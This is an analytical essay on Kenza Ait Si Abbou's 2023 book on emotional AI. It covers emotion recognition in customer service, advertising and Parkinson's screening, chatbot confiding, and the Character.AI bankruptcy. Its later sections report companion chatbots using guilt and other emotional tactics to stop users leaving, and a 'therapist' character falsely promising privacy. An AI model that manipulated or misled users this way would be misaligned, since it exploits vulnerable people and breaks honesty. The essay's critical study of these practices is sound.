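# Kenza Ait Si Abbou's book "Menschenversteher" (2023) on emotional AI

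## The book, its author and its main claim

*Menschenversteher* is a German popular non-fiction book about machines that recognise or imitate human emotions. The engineer Kenza Ait Si Abbou wrote it, and Droemer in Munich published it on 1 March 2023. Its subtitle is *Wie Emotionale Künstliche Intelligenz unseren Alltag erobert* ("How emotional artificial intelligence is conquering our everyday lives"). The hardback has 256 pages, according to jpc's catalogue, and cost 20 euros in Germany when it came out. Audible lists an audiobook, read by Tanja Esche, that runs for eight hours and twelve minutes.

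The book is for people who use technology without building it. In the press release *Die Menschenversteher*, its publisher, Droemer Knaur, presents it as an overdue "relationship guide" to machines already in daily life. The publisher highlights software that gauges the mood of complaining customers and future diagnostic instruments that read faces for early signs of Parkinson's disease. It then asks who profits, how the technology affects the way people live together, and how people can shape it so that it does not get out of hand. The publisher also mentions *Ich bin dein Mensch*, Maria Schrader's 2021 film about a scientist who tries out a humanoid robot built to be her ideal partner.

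### An engineer's career

Ait Si Abbou, born in Morocco in 1981, finished school in Fès and studied electrical engineering and telecommunications in Valencia and Barcelona. She then took a master's degree in Berlin. Startupnight's profile *Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini* says the degree was in project management and adds that she also studied Chinese in China. From 2011 to 2021 she worked for Deutsche Telekom, the last three years as a senior manager for robotics and artificial intelligence. In 2021 she moved to IBM. Droemer Knaur describes her job there as selling AI products. Her title was Director of Client Engineering for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which she still held in April 2023, when she appeared in Siemens' podcast episode *Kenza Ait Si Abbou* (2023).

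Six months after publication, she moved to Fiege, a family-owned logistics company. She joined its executive board on 1 September 2023 to run IT and digital services, and became its chief technology officer. She left the board on 31 May 2025 to work as an independent consultant, by mutual agreement according to Fiege (2025), and continued to advise the company. According to Rise of AI's speaker page *Kenza Ait Si Abbou*, she is now chief executive of scailers GmbH, which she founded. The firm advises executive teams on AI strategy, according to Creative Destruction Lab's profile *Kenza Ait*.

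Ait Si Abbou comes to emotional AI from engineering and management, not from the psychology of emotion. Her publisher, Droemer Knaur, advertises this background and promises reports from practice. Her employer was also selling AI when the book appeared. Neither her background nor her employer's business counts against her argument, but her claims about how well machines read people are a practitioner's judgement, and the measurements have to come from other sources.

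Ait Si Abbou's first book, *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* ("Don't panic, it's only technology"), came out in August 2020 and made *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller list. A children's book about a robot followed in 2022. *Keine Panik* begins at a workshop for children between six and twelve. When asked whether Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is intelligent, all the children say yes, because it knows everything. After they program some robots, several of which run on Alexa, they say no, and one explains, "Because I tell it what to do!" Ait Si Abbou wants adults to have the same experience. She explains algorithms, models and machine learning without formulas, because in her workshops she had seen people's fear shrink once they understood what went on inside the machine.

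In 2020 she offered the reassurance that humans program the machines, and that nobody should have anything to fear if they do it well, though she added at once that the hard question is what doing it well means. *Menschenversteher* starts from a less comfortable position, since a program that reads its user's mood does something the user did not tell it to do and may not notice. The publishers' blurbs happen to reflect this change. Gräfe und Unzer sold the first book as an *Erziehungsratgeber*, a guide to bringing up children, with the machines as the children, while Droemer calls the second a *Beziehungsratgeber*, a guide to relationships.

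### Recognising, imitating, having

Ait Si Abbou gives her plainest definition of emotional AI in a May 2023 interview with HTGF, a German fund that invests in young technology companies (*Interview with Kenza Ait Si Abbou*, 2023). She defines it as a machine's ability to recognise and analyse human emotions. Machines can read people and, "to a certain extent", imitate them, but they do not have emotions.

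Recognising, imitating and having an emotion are three separate abilities. A program that listens to a complaint call and marks the caller as angry is recognising an emotion, though it may be wrong. A chatbot that answers bad news with "I'm so sorry, that must be hard" is imitating one. To have an emotion, a program would have to feel the anger or sorrow itself, and Ait Si Abbou holds that no machine does.

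Recognition and imitation are also independent of each other. The call-centre program may never speak to the caller, and a chatbot can produce a sympathetic sentence without having measured anything about the reader. Proving that software does one well therefore doesn't prove that it does the other.

Both the idea and the German term *emotionale künstliche Intelligenz* predate the 2023 book. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn had written an overview of the subject for the publisher Reclam two years earlier. She described care robots, companion robots for lonely people and sex robots, and called the discipline still rather young.

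The research field behind emotional AI is affective computing. For almost fifty years, computer science and the study of emotion had little to do with each other, as Tuschling and Weber-Guskar recount in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*. That changed in the 1990s, when neuroscientists such as Antonio Damasio and Joseph LeDoux were giving emotion a larger place in their accounts of the mind. Rosalind Picard, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the idea to computers and published the field's founding book in 1997. She defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", which covers both software that detects feelings and software designed to cause them. The field's big technical advance came around 2010, when facial recognition had improved and wearable sensors could track heart rate, skin resistance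 and patterns of body heat. Since then, affective computing has largely merged with machine learning, and large language models have brought it into ordinary conversation.

Picard's early programme sounds bolder than Ait Si Abbou's on machines that have emotions. Mediamatic's notice of *Affective Computing* summarises Picard's view that computers need the ability to recognise and understand emotions, and "even to have and express" them, if they are to be truly intelligent and deal naturally with people. The two disagree less than it seems, because "having" an emotion can mean two things. It can mean having a mechanism that does what the emotion does. Fear makes an animal drop what it is doing and get out of danger, and an engineer can build a mechanism with the same effect into a robot. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar mention a robot for a Mars mission whose built-in "fear" was supposed to make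 it very cautious. Having fear can also mean feeling it, which requires consciousness, and they point out that affective computing has not so far tried to produce this feeling.

Ait Si Abbou's denial makes most sense if she means feeling in this conscious sense, so a cautious Mars robot is not a counterexample. She does not rule out that machines could one day be conscious. When HTGF asked her whether machine consciousness would come, she said that it would not with today's knowledge and that nobody could yet predict the coming decades.

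### The "bold theory"

HTGF also asked her whether machines were starting to understand people, as the title suggests. "That is indeed the bold theory that I'm setting out," she replied. She said that for the first time there is a "species" (a word she was unsure about) that can understand and read humans, and that one might even say it does so better than humans do.

In the interview, she supports this by saying that people have begun to hold serious conversations with AI systems. They confide intimate secrets and talk about their childhood because they trust the machine not to tell anyone. At the same time, they have less and less time for each other and find it harder to summon the energy for other people's problems. A growing number of applications fill this gap by offering deep, emotional conversation, which leaves users feeling understood. She concludes that the machine appears empathetic,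 "but it's all just a simulation".

Droemer Knaur, the book's publisher, argues for a similar conclusion on different grounds. According to its summary, some AI already understands feelings better than humans can, because high-resolution cameras and extremely sensitive sensors pick up facial expressions, gestures and brain waves. Ait Si Abbou instead attributes the advantage to attention, since an AI listener is always available and never tired.

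The two claims need different evidence. To test the publisher's, a researcher would have to compare the machine's and a human observer's judgments with what the person really felt, which is hard to establish. To test Ait Si Abbou's, the researcher would ask users whether they felt understood and then check whether they were better off for it. Success on one test would be little evidence of success on the other. A wristband may detect a jump in heart rate that no friend would have noticed without indicating its cause, and a chatbot may comfort someone at two in the morning using only typed text.

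The phrase "better than us" also doesn't specify who "us" is, which could be a spouse of twenty years or a stranger in a call centre. Her reasoning in the interview suggests she means friends and relatives who are too busy to listen. If so, "better" largely means "more available", which is a weaker claim than the publisher's and much easier to believe.

One premise of Ait Si Abbou's argument looks doubtful. She told HTGF that people trust the machine because "we know that it won't tell anyone else". Many users may well feel this, but a company operates the machine and may keep what they type. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar count privacy among the most widespread criticisms of affective computing. Later in the same interview, Ait Si Abbou herself lists privacy among the problems that come to light only after firms have rushed a technology to market. Her argument still holds if we replace "know"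 with "assume", because people confide in a listener they believe to be discreet, whether or not they are right.

She is also more careful about the present than her main claim suggests. When asked how well machines can already read people, she answered that "we're still right at the beginning", and pointed to chatbots and to market research that tests advertisements by measuring bodily reactions. Her publisher went further with the phrase "already today". She declined to call the development good or bad and asked for more social research. Judging by these answers, her thesis is mostly about where the technology is going.

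The title has the same tension, because it describes the machine as someone who understands people, while her definition covers only recognition, analysis and imitation. *Menschenversteher* joins *Menschen*, "people", to *Versteher*, "one who understands", and HTGF translates it as "Understanding humans". German readers will probably hear an echo of *Frauenversteher*, a half-mocking word for a man who prides himself on understanding women.

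The word "understand" is open to dispute here. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar are wary of industry language that credits computers with understanding or empathy. They object that affective computing works by pattern recognition, which has to abstract from the individual even when developers trained the system on that person's own data. Such a system sorts a face or a sentence into a type, whereas a friend who understands someone's silence at dinner draws on what happened to that person last week.

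Ait Si Abbou could answer that she uses the word "understand" loosely, as most people do, for a machine that gets somebody right. She did so in her first book, where she recalls that her early mobile phones kept changing "Kenza" to "Kenya". Each new generation needed fewer corrections, until her iPhone 8 had "understood" after a few that she wanted to write Kenza. The phone had adapted to a pattern, which was useful, but nobody would call that insight into her as a person. If her 2023 thesis means the same kind of understanding applied to moods, it is plausible and rather modest. It is bold if she means understanding as it exists between people, but her remark about simulation suggests that she does not want to go that far.

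### Three months after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three months before the book came out. Given how long a hardback takes to produce, Ait Si Abbou had almost certainly written most of it before ChatGPT's release. The timing was still lucky, because the book is about people who confide in machines, and millions of people were just then having their first long conversation with one.

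She was not especially impressed by the new program. She told HTGF that the technology had been around for years and had only recently reached consumers, and that she did not think it was mature enough yet for widespread use.

In the weeks around publication, the public argued mostly about whether machines can feel, which Ait Si Abbou denies. Weber-Guskar, in *Gefühle der Zukunft*, a book she began to think about in spring 2023, recalls an experienced reporter's conversation with a chatbot that gave its name as Sydney. He called the exchange one of the most bewildering of his career. Some academics dismissed talk of feelings in such systems as complete nonsense. The philosopher David Chalmers held that, strictly speaking, theory could not rule out that a language system might develop consciousness, and with it the possibility of feeling something. Ait Si Abbou's answer to HTGF falls between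 these two positions, though it is much closer to the sceptics' on present machines.

Droemer's press release ends with a short text, printed under the book's subtitle, that a note says ChatGPT generated in January 2023. The text lists four uses of emotional AI: voice assistants that choose music to suit the user's mood, chatbots that respond to emotions in messages, marketing that adjusts its offers to a shopper's state of mind, and medical support that adapts to a patient's feelings. It ends with a caution about accuracy and about turning a recognised emotion into a suitable response.

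ChatGPT produced this list, so it is not evidence of what Ait Si Abbou wrote. It overlaps only loosely with the publisher's summary. Both mention medicine, but the publisher means instruments that help diagnose Parkinson's disease from a patient's face, while ChatGPT's example is treatment that responds to how the patient feels.

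## Reading emotions: complaint calls, advertising tests and Parkinson's disease

Software that recognises emotions usually works in four steps. A sensor records, for example, a face, a voice or a pulse. A program reduces the recording to measurements, which engineers call features. A model trained on labelled examples assigns an emotion to those measurements. Finally, a company or an authority acts on the result.

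Faces are the best-known case. In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen began developing the Facial Action Coding System, a code for facial movements that later inspired automatic systems. Misselhorn (2021) explains in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Empathie* that every visible muscle movement has a number. Raised cheeks are unit 6 and raised corners of the mouth are unit 12, and together they stand for joy. Drawn-together eyebrows, raised upper eyelids, tense lower eyelids and pressed lips together stand for fear.

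The labels usually come from Ekman too. He held that all humans share six basic emotions (fear, joy, anger, sadness, surprise and disgust) and that people everywhere recognise the expression for each. To train a model, people sort pictures into these six categories, and the model learns which patterns go with each.

Errors can occur at every step. The sensor may record badly. Park, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, lists poor framing of the face among the faults that spoil videos people make at home without supervision. The features may also leave out important context. Alexa Hagerty, who studies the ethics of AI at Cambridge, helped to build a website where visitors tell winks from blinks in photographs. People can do this, but the site's emotion recognition model can't, because the difference depends on context. She describes the game in *We Cannot Begin to Talk About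 Benefits*, a 2021 Goethe-Institut interview.

The labels are the weakest point, because someone who marks a stranger's photograph as "angry" is guessing, and the model learns to reproduce the guess. *Emotionserkennung als Hoffnungsgebiet für KI?* (2024, updated November 2025), a briefing for Austria's parliament by the Austrian Academy of Sciences, similarly argues that nobody can observe an emotion directly, so nobody can verify that what is measured in its place corresponds to it. Labelling can also bring prejudice into the system. Hagerty cites a study in which systems consistently rated Black people's faces as angrier than white people's, whatever the expression.

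A company may not know what to do even when a program labels an emotion correctly. Misselhorn points out that an emotion is normally about something, and gives the example of Anne, who is angry with Franz because he broke her pencil on purpose. A program that correctly detects Anne's anger still has no information about Franz or the pencil.

### Complaint calls

The publisher, Droemer Knaur, was right that companies were already assessing the mood of complaining customers when the book came out, but the methods were often simpler than its talk of sensitive sensors suggests. *Kundenservice empathisch gestalten*, a 2021 survey of the field by Fronemann, Janssen and Pollmann of the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering in Stuttgart, describes hotlines where the caller first talks to a voice bot. Software estimates the caller's mood from the tone of voice and how much the caller says,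 and the employee who takes over sees the estimate on a screen.

Chatbots in customer service used cruder methods. Some rated a customer's agitation as green, orange or red by counting words, on the assumption that upset people write more. This method could rate a patient customer who explains a faulty invoice in three paragraphs as more agitated than one who types "Cancel everything." Other chatbots looked for telltale words such as "complaint" or *Unverschämtheit* ("outrageous").

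Fronemann and her co-authors warn that voice analysis is not always reliable either, because many people with a complaint don't sound aggressive and callers may behave differently when they know they are talking to a machine. In one of their better examples, a railway that cancels trains late in the evening needs no emotion recognition, because it can safely assume that the passengers who get in touch are unhappy.

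The company gains most from such a system, since it can calm customers before they leave. Its employees also gain if they know what kind of call is coming. A caller may reach a human sooner. The Fraunhofer researchers recommend this for people shaking with rage, since they believe no artificial system can get through to them.

In return, the caller gives up control over her voice, which she can't easily withhold on the phone as she could her date of birth. Her reactions can also become part of her customer record. Fronemann and colleagues mention companies that can look up whether a voucher pacified somebody last time. This helps an employee to be considerate, but the company can also use it to estimate how cheaply it can settle the next complaint. The researchers see a risk that people who complain often will wait longer than those whom the company has classed as "A customers", which a caller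 would have no way of noticing.

The employee's voice is also on the call, and EU law has since banned most emotion recognition from biometric data at work.

### Advertising tests

In the advertising tests that Ait Si Abbou mentioned to HTGF, bodily measurements replace questions to the people taking part.

Economists are less inclined than they were to see customers as rational maximisers, as Misselhorn notes, and companies want tools that take feelings into account. Test viewers may not know why they like an advertisement, or may be too polite to admit that it bored them. Measurements of heart rate, pupil width and muscle activity appeal to advertisers because they seem to avoid both problems.

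But they don't show what the reaction means. Misselhorn discusses football fans whose national team has been knocked out of the World Cup in the first round. One is sad and another is ashamed, and she argues that the difference lies in whether each fan judges the event as a loss or as an embarrassment, not in how the two emotions feel. If the feeling itself doesn't determine which emotion it is, a pulse reading will hardly do so. If viewers' hearts beat faster during an insurance advertisement, they may be moved by the rescued family, frightened by the car crash or annoyed by the music, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them.

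An advertiser can tolerate some of this uncertainty because it only needs an average over many viewers to choose between two versions of a film. Mistakes about individuals partly cancel out, as long as they are not all biased in the same direction. Bodily measurement is therefore easier to defend here than in a complaint call, where the company acts on its reading of one person. But it works best as a supplement to asking viewers questions, whereas Ait Si Abbou describes it as a replacement.

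The advertiser benefits most. A participant in a laboratory test has at least agreed to take part and knows about the sensors. But she gives up the chance to edit her answer, because she cannot hide a widening pupil as she could an opinion.

People get a much worse deal outside the laboratory. The ÖAW researchers describe plans to film shoppers' faces with surveillance cameras, analyse their reactions to particular products and play them matching advertisements. These shoppers have not consented and get, at best, more relevant advertisements. Hagerty said in 2021 that companies used emotion recognition largely without the public's knowledge or consent, and that outsiders mostly did not know where it was used.

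### Feelings people did not choose to share

Most people hide their feelings several times a day, usually for decent reasons, as when they appear calm in front of a frightened child. Emotion recognition is attractive partly because it is supposed to reveal such hidden feelings. According to Misselhorn, Ekman's code became famous because it covers micro-expressions, movements that last a fraction of a second and are supposed to betray concealed emotions. Ekman worked with the CIA and the US Department of Homeland Security, whose staff were to learn to spot terrorists in this way. The EU later funded iBorderCtrl, a lie detector meant to analyse the micro-expressions of travellers from outside the EU.

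If the method works, it takes away people's choice about what to reveal and to whom. Ordinary consent doesn't protect them well, because they can only agree to disclose what they know they are disclosing. In the small survey by Fronemann and colleagues, with 35 responses, more than three quarters said they did not know, or only partly knew, which data they were already handing over in exchange for personal recommendations. Facial expressions are harder to keep track of than the ordinary customer data in that survey, since few people could say how their eyebrows moved during a video call.

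The ÖAW researchers add that the watcher often has more power than the person watched, as at a border or in a job interview. They also worry about advertising that draws on emotional states customers are unaware of, using data from services that people joined for other reasons, such as following the news.

One can consistently complain that such systems expose people's feelings and that they get those feelings wrong, because both harm the person. A correct reading discloses something private, while a false one attributes to them an emotion they didn't have. The false reading is hard to disprove because no measurement could settle the matter. A traveller whom the software has marked as deceptive can only insist that she is honest, and her denial proves little because a liar would say the same.

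### Do machines read feelings better than people?

The publisher claims that cameras and sensors already let some AI read feelings better than people do. Whether that is true depends partly on how often the AI's readings are wrong.

The main objection is that faces are unreliable signs of feeling. Misselhorn compares the fear of a dangerous predator with the fear of a stock market crash. The first may come with a typical face and an urge to flee, freeze or fight. The second doesn't seem to have a particular expression, and a terrified investor can look calm while reading a screen. Emotional AI concentrates on the basic emotions, because they suit an algorithm, and much less on complex ones such as jealousy or nostalgia, although these make up a good part of what people would want a machine to understand.

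Expressions also occur without the emotion. On Hagerty's website, visitors can pull a quick series of faces at the camera, and the model attributes emotions to them that they don't have. In their 2025 update, the ÖAW researchers still fundamentally doubt that these systems are reliable. Drawing on a large 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, they conclude that the emotions that face-reading models assign often don't reflect how much expressions vary across everyday situations and cultures. They also quote the European Commission, which has "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of such systems.

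The best reply is that a modern system doesn't have to rely on the face or be built on the idea of six universal expressions. It can combine tone of voice, choice of words, the situation and the person's history, much as a friend does. Fronemann and her co-authors recommend such a combination. The ÖAW researchers grant that large language models have made emotion recognition increasingly effective in text, where writers often name what they feel. People misread faces too, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

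This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines can't recognise emotions at all, and the wink test of 2021 would be a poor guide to a system that analyses the whole scene. But it does little for the publisher, because the improvement comes from context and language instead of sharper cameras. It also makes the privacy problem worse, because a program will judge today's silence better if it has a record of last week's quarrel.

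The claim that a model recognizes emotions better than people do is also hard to prove. When human judges supply the labels, the model's test score measures how far it agrees with them, so a perfect score would mean that it judges exactly as they do. The model could be faster and more consistent than the judges, but the test couldn't show that it was more accurate. The obvious independent check is to ask people what they feel, which advertisers were hoping to avoid.

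Droemer Knaur's press release cites no test comparing machines with people. Ait Si Abbou's phrase "right at the beginning" now seems more accurate than her publisher's claim when applied to faces, but it looks too cautious for text.

### Smiles and Parkinson's disease

The publisher's medical example, the early detection of Parkinson's disease, looks like the strongest case for machines that read faces. Two years after the book came out, researchers led from the University of Rochester published a large study of this idea in *NEJM AI*. *AI-Enabled Parkinson’s Disease Screening Using Smile Videos* (Adnan, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of about 88% with ordinary consumer cameras.

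The method relies on hypomimia, a reduction in facial movement. Parkinson's disease causes it in many patients by destroying nerve cells that produce dopamine. These patients smile less broadly, blink less often and may have trouble keeping their lips closed at rest. Neurologists look for these signs in a standard examination.

*Unmasking Parkinson's Disease with Smiles* (Adnan, Islam and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. Participants sat in front of a webcam and made three faces: a smile, a look of disgust and a look of surprise. They held each as expressively as they could for a few seconds, relaxed and repeated it three times. Software tracked the muscle movements and 478 points on the face, then calculated averages and variations, for example in how far the corners of the mouth rose. A combination of 18 models then sorted the participants into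 those with and without the disease. The smile was the most informative expression.

The published study covered 1,452 people, 391 of whom had Parkinson's disease, according to *Machine learning models effectively screened for Parkinson's disease using smile videos* (Xi and Shroff, 2025). The researchers also tested the finished model on two groups whose videos they had not used in training. At a clinic in the United States, it detected 80.0% of the people with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 80.5% of those without it (specificity). In Bangladesh, sensitivity was 71.4% and specificity was 86.8%.

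These are respectable results, and they contradict Hagerty's verdict that nobody can begin to talk about benefits, if it is applied to every analysis of faces. But the model had learned to predict a diagnosis, not an emotion. The participants smiled because they were instructed to, and whether they felt cheerful made no difference to the task. The researchers could calculate error rates largely because a doctor can examine a patient and establish with reasonable confidence whether she has Parkinson's disease, while no comparable examination exists for disappointment. Some labels were still uncertain, since 91 of the 256 patients in the 2023 version had reported the diagnosis themselves.

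The symptom can make emotion recognition fail. Adnan and colleagues mention an older experiment in which Bandini and other researchers trained a model to recognise expressions and tested it on 17 patients and 17 healthy people. It did well on the healthy group but often classed the patients' expressions as neutral. A patient may be delighted to see her grandchildren and barely show it. Software that infers her feelings from her face will then misjudge them, even though accurate measurements of her face can help to detect her illness.

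The claim that the software outdoes doctors also needs some care. *Say Cheese to Detect Parkinson’s*, the announcement from Rochester's ROC HCI laboratory, refers to facial cues "invisible to the human eye". The 2023 version compares the model's accuracy with published averages for clinicians, which are about 74% for non-specialists and 80% for specialists at a first appointment. Those doctors had examined different patients under different conditions, so the figures are not directly comparable.

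The other is early detection. The patients in the study already had a diagnosis or said they did. In the 2023 version, the researchers knew how long 121 of them had had it, and the time was two years or less for only 14. To show that the method finds the disease early, researchers would have to film people who seem healthy and follow them for years.

Screening is also harder than the accuracy figure suggests, because few participants are ill. If 1,000 people recorded a smile and 10 of them had Parkinson's disease, the software, with the rates from the American clinic, would correctly flag 8 of the 10 and miss 2. It would also wrongly flag 19.5% of the 990 healthy people, or about 193. Only about one in 25 of the 201 people flagged would have the disease.

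At the better rates from the 2023 version's internal test (76.8% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity), the same crowd would produce about 8 correct alarms and 85 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be correct. In the Bangladeshi group, where patients were also a small minority, only 35.7% of the alarms were correct.

A result like this can still be useful. An alarm would raise a person's estimated chance of being ill from 1% to about 4%, and a neurologist could then examine her. But the researchers want to help places where neurologists are scarce, such as Bangladesh, which had 86 for more than 140 million people in 2014. Two hundred referrals to find eight patients would be a heavy load there. ROC HCI acknowledges that the method needs further validation and regulatory review before clinics can use it.

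Parkinson's screening is the only one of the three examples in which the person being analyzed stands to gain the most. She may get treatment sooner, and the health system saves money if the screening works. But she has to provide a video of her face and risks a frightening false alarm. Adnan and colleagues imagine a phone app that would, with the user's consent, assess facial expressions in the background and suggest a medical appointment when necessary. Consent is very important in that plan because an employer or insurer who ran the same analysis on a recorded video interview might learn, or wrongly conclude, that an applicant had a disease she didn't know about.

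## Simulating empathy: chatbots and care robots

Ait Si Abbou's account of chatbots is based more on how people behave towards machines than on how well machines read people. She told HTGF that people have too little time for one another and so confide in a machine whose empathy is "just a simulation".

She offered no figures for the shortage. It is easier to document that people confide in chatbots. At a Munich conference in March 2026, Jessica Szczuka of the University of Duisburg-Essen cited early studies in which 16 to 18% of singles had already experimented with romantic or intimate AI conversations, according to the research centre RC Trust (2026). "Experimented" could mean a single conversation or a year of nightly ones, so the percentages don't show how many people rely on a machine. Döveling (2026) notes in *KI-Chatbots* that young people in particular also take questions about their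 mental health to ChatGPT and other chatbots.

### Care workers who name their robots

The notes to a March 2023 podcast episode with Ait Si Abbou, from the German broadcaster ntv, mention care workers who name their robots and talk to them. This example only partly fits her account. Care workers are short of time, but they spend their shifts among residents and colleagues, and someone who says good morning to a robot in the corridor isn't confiding a secret. People can talk to a robot in this way even if it doesn't recognise feelings or answer.

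A simpler explanation is that "we tend to humanize everything," as the psychologist and philosopher Agnieszka Wykowska says in *My avatar and me*, a DW documentary about robots as social partners. She says that people see faces even in car bonnets, and that the tendency grows stronger when a robot behaves like a human. If she is right, the user supplies part of the empathy that a machine seems to have, so feeling understood is weak evidence of what the machine can do.

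The documentary also visits a care home in Rendsburg, in northern Germany, where Hannes Eilers of the Kiel University of Applied Sciences tests robots for health insurers. The robots sing with the residents, who can enjoy the songs even if the robots don't recognise their emotions accurately. The robots ease the shortage that Ait Si Abbou describes if carers spend the time saved with residents, but if the home cuts a post instead, residents may lose a carer who would have noticed when one of them stopped eating.

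### "It won't tell anyone else"

Ait Si Abbou says people trust chatbots because they expect them to be discreet: "we know that it won't tell anyone else". The bankruptcy of Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, has been an unusually direct test of that expectation.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would seek a buyer under court supervision and close the platform if nobody offered to keep it running. Its assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

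In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale. They pointed out that users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The records linked each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged that user. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data on request, and could have passed the data on. Yet Character.AI had assured users in that policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

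The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million and had been formed one day before Character.AI selected it, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. The judge insisted on disclosure, which revealed the backer to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

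Character.AI said on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. User data moves with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, saying that the new owner will run the service and users will keep their characters and conversations. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

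The company has a point about continuity. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years may badly want it to remember her, which it can only do if the new owner gets the chat records. Excluding minors' accounts also partly meets one of the states' main demands. The states objected to the sale of chats that users had written as minors, but the company said it would exclude only the accounts of users who are under 18 now, so a 19-year-old's conversations from when she was 16 would apparently go to the buyer.

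Removing an account may not remove everything the company took from it. Character.AI says it trains its models on people's conversations, and the models are part of the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that such models may retain personal information, which others can sometimes recover. He wants the court to find out how the company built them before anyone buys them. An earlier order, obtained by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2022, went further and required WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with personal information from children under 13.

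So Ait Si Abbou's "we know" was wrong in this case, though the product encouraged users to believe their chats were private. When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI "therapist", it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones quotes the reply from a filing by the attorneys general.

In stol.it's *Die Maschine als Vertraute*, the psychiatrist Roger Pycha gives availability as the main reason people bond with machines. He says that people need to talk when something is troubling them, and friends and professionals often make them wait. The sooner people can share a problem, the closer the relationship feels, so a machine creates a bond just by always being there. Discretion can't explain this bond, because a diary also keeps secrets and most people don't feel that their diary understands them.

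Ait Si Abbou already explains part of the appeal by availability when she mentions friends who have no time, so she could drop the claim about secrecy or narrow it. People who confide in a chatbot may care mainly that it won't tell anyone they know. A teenager who is afraid of her mother's reaction gets that kind of discretion even if a company in another country stores every word. She would probably worry less about the auction than about a sister with access to her phone. If people think this way, news of data sales will change their behaviour less than privacy advocates hope. They would still need protection, and Szczuka says that privacy-preserving designs are often technically feasible but that companies don't use them consistently.

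### From comfort to manipulation

A sympathetic reply becomes manipulative when a person or system uses someone's feelings to steer her in a way she would reject if she saw what was going on. Sympathetic words aren't manipulative in themselves. Waiters and nurses also say friendly things without feeling much, and few people object.

*Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025), a position paper from a spring school at the Sorbonne, describes how simulated empathy can lead to exploitation. A machine that mirrors users' tone or comforts them gains their trust, so they stay longer and disclose more. The system then has information about what frightens or flatters them, while they have attributed a personality to it and may overestimate its insight. If its owner profits from long conversations, replies that keep users talking can take priority over replies that would help them. The paper adds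 that a system may exploit vulnerable users inadvertently, even if nobody at the company planned it.

They also report that users who know they are talking to a machine still form deep attachments. When the company behind Replika, a popular companion chatbot, removed features such as erotic role play, users described grief and betrayal. This makes Ait Si Abbou's word "just" less reassuring, because a user can accept that the empathy is simulated and still be heartbroken when it stops.

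In *The risks and potentials of AI companions*, the anthropologist Önder Celik quotes a design agency that worked on Replika. The agency had identified lonely adults with mental health problems as the core niche and concluded that this "could be monetized in a variety of ways". Celik argues that AI companion companies would lose revenue if their users became less lonely. That doesn't necessarily follow, because people who feel better may keep paying, as they do at a gym. But a company that measures its success in minutes of conversation will struggle to tell users it has helped from those who can't stop.

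Goodbyes are a good place to look for manipulation because the user has just said she wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots rather than just closing the app. On three apps, nearly a quarter of users did. The researchers then examined 1,200 replies to farewells on six popular companion apps. Roughly two in five used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as making her feel guilty or hinting that she would miss something.

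They also ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. That is the largest effect, and it looks so large partly because hardly anyone has much to add after an ordinary goodbye. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, so even a company that cares only about money has some reason to avoid them.

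One of the apps, Flourish, was designed for well-being and mental health and showed no sign of such manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that manipulative design is not inevitable. This fits Ait Si Abbou's view of who is responsible. She told HTGF that people need not fear the technology itself, but that the humans involved have not always had the best intentions and that too much focus on profit makes matters worse.

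More serious accusations have reached the courts. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. As Jones recounts, she accused the company of using a manipulative chatbot that drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and strengthened his thoughts of suicide. The case was settled, leaving the company's responsibility unresolved. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first American state to sue a chatbot company, according to *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US* (Swift, 2026). The state alleges that Character.AI induces people to reveal their most private thoughts and then manipulates them. Ait Si Abbou describes this kind of confiding, which the state treats as the first stage of the harm.

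### Less lonely or more?

In 2023 Ait Si Abbou thought it "too early to say" whether any of this was good or bad and left the question to social research.

The best-known study since then is a 2025 trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. About 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* reports that heavy users felt lonelier and were more emotionally attached to the chatbot.

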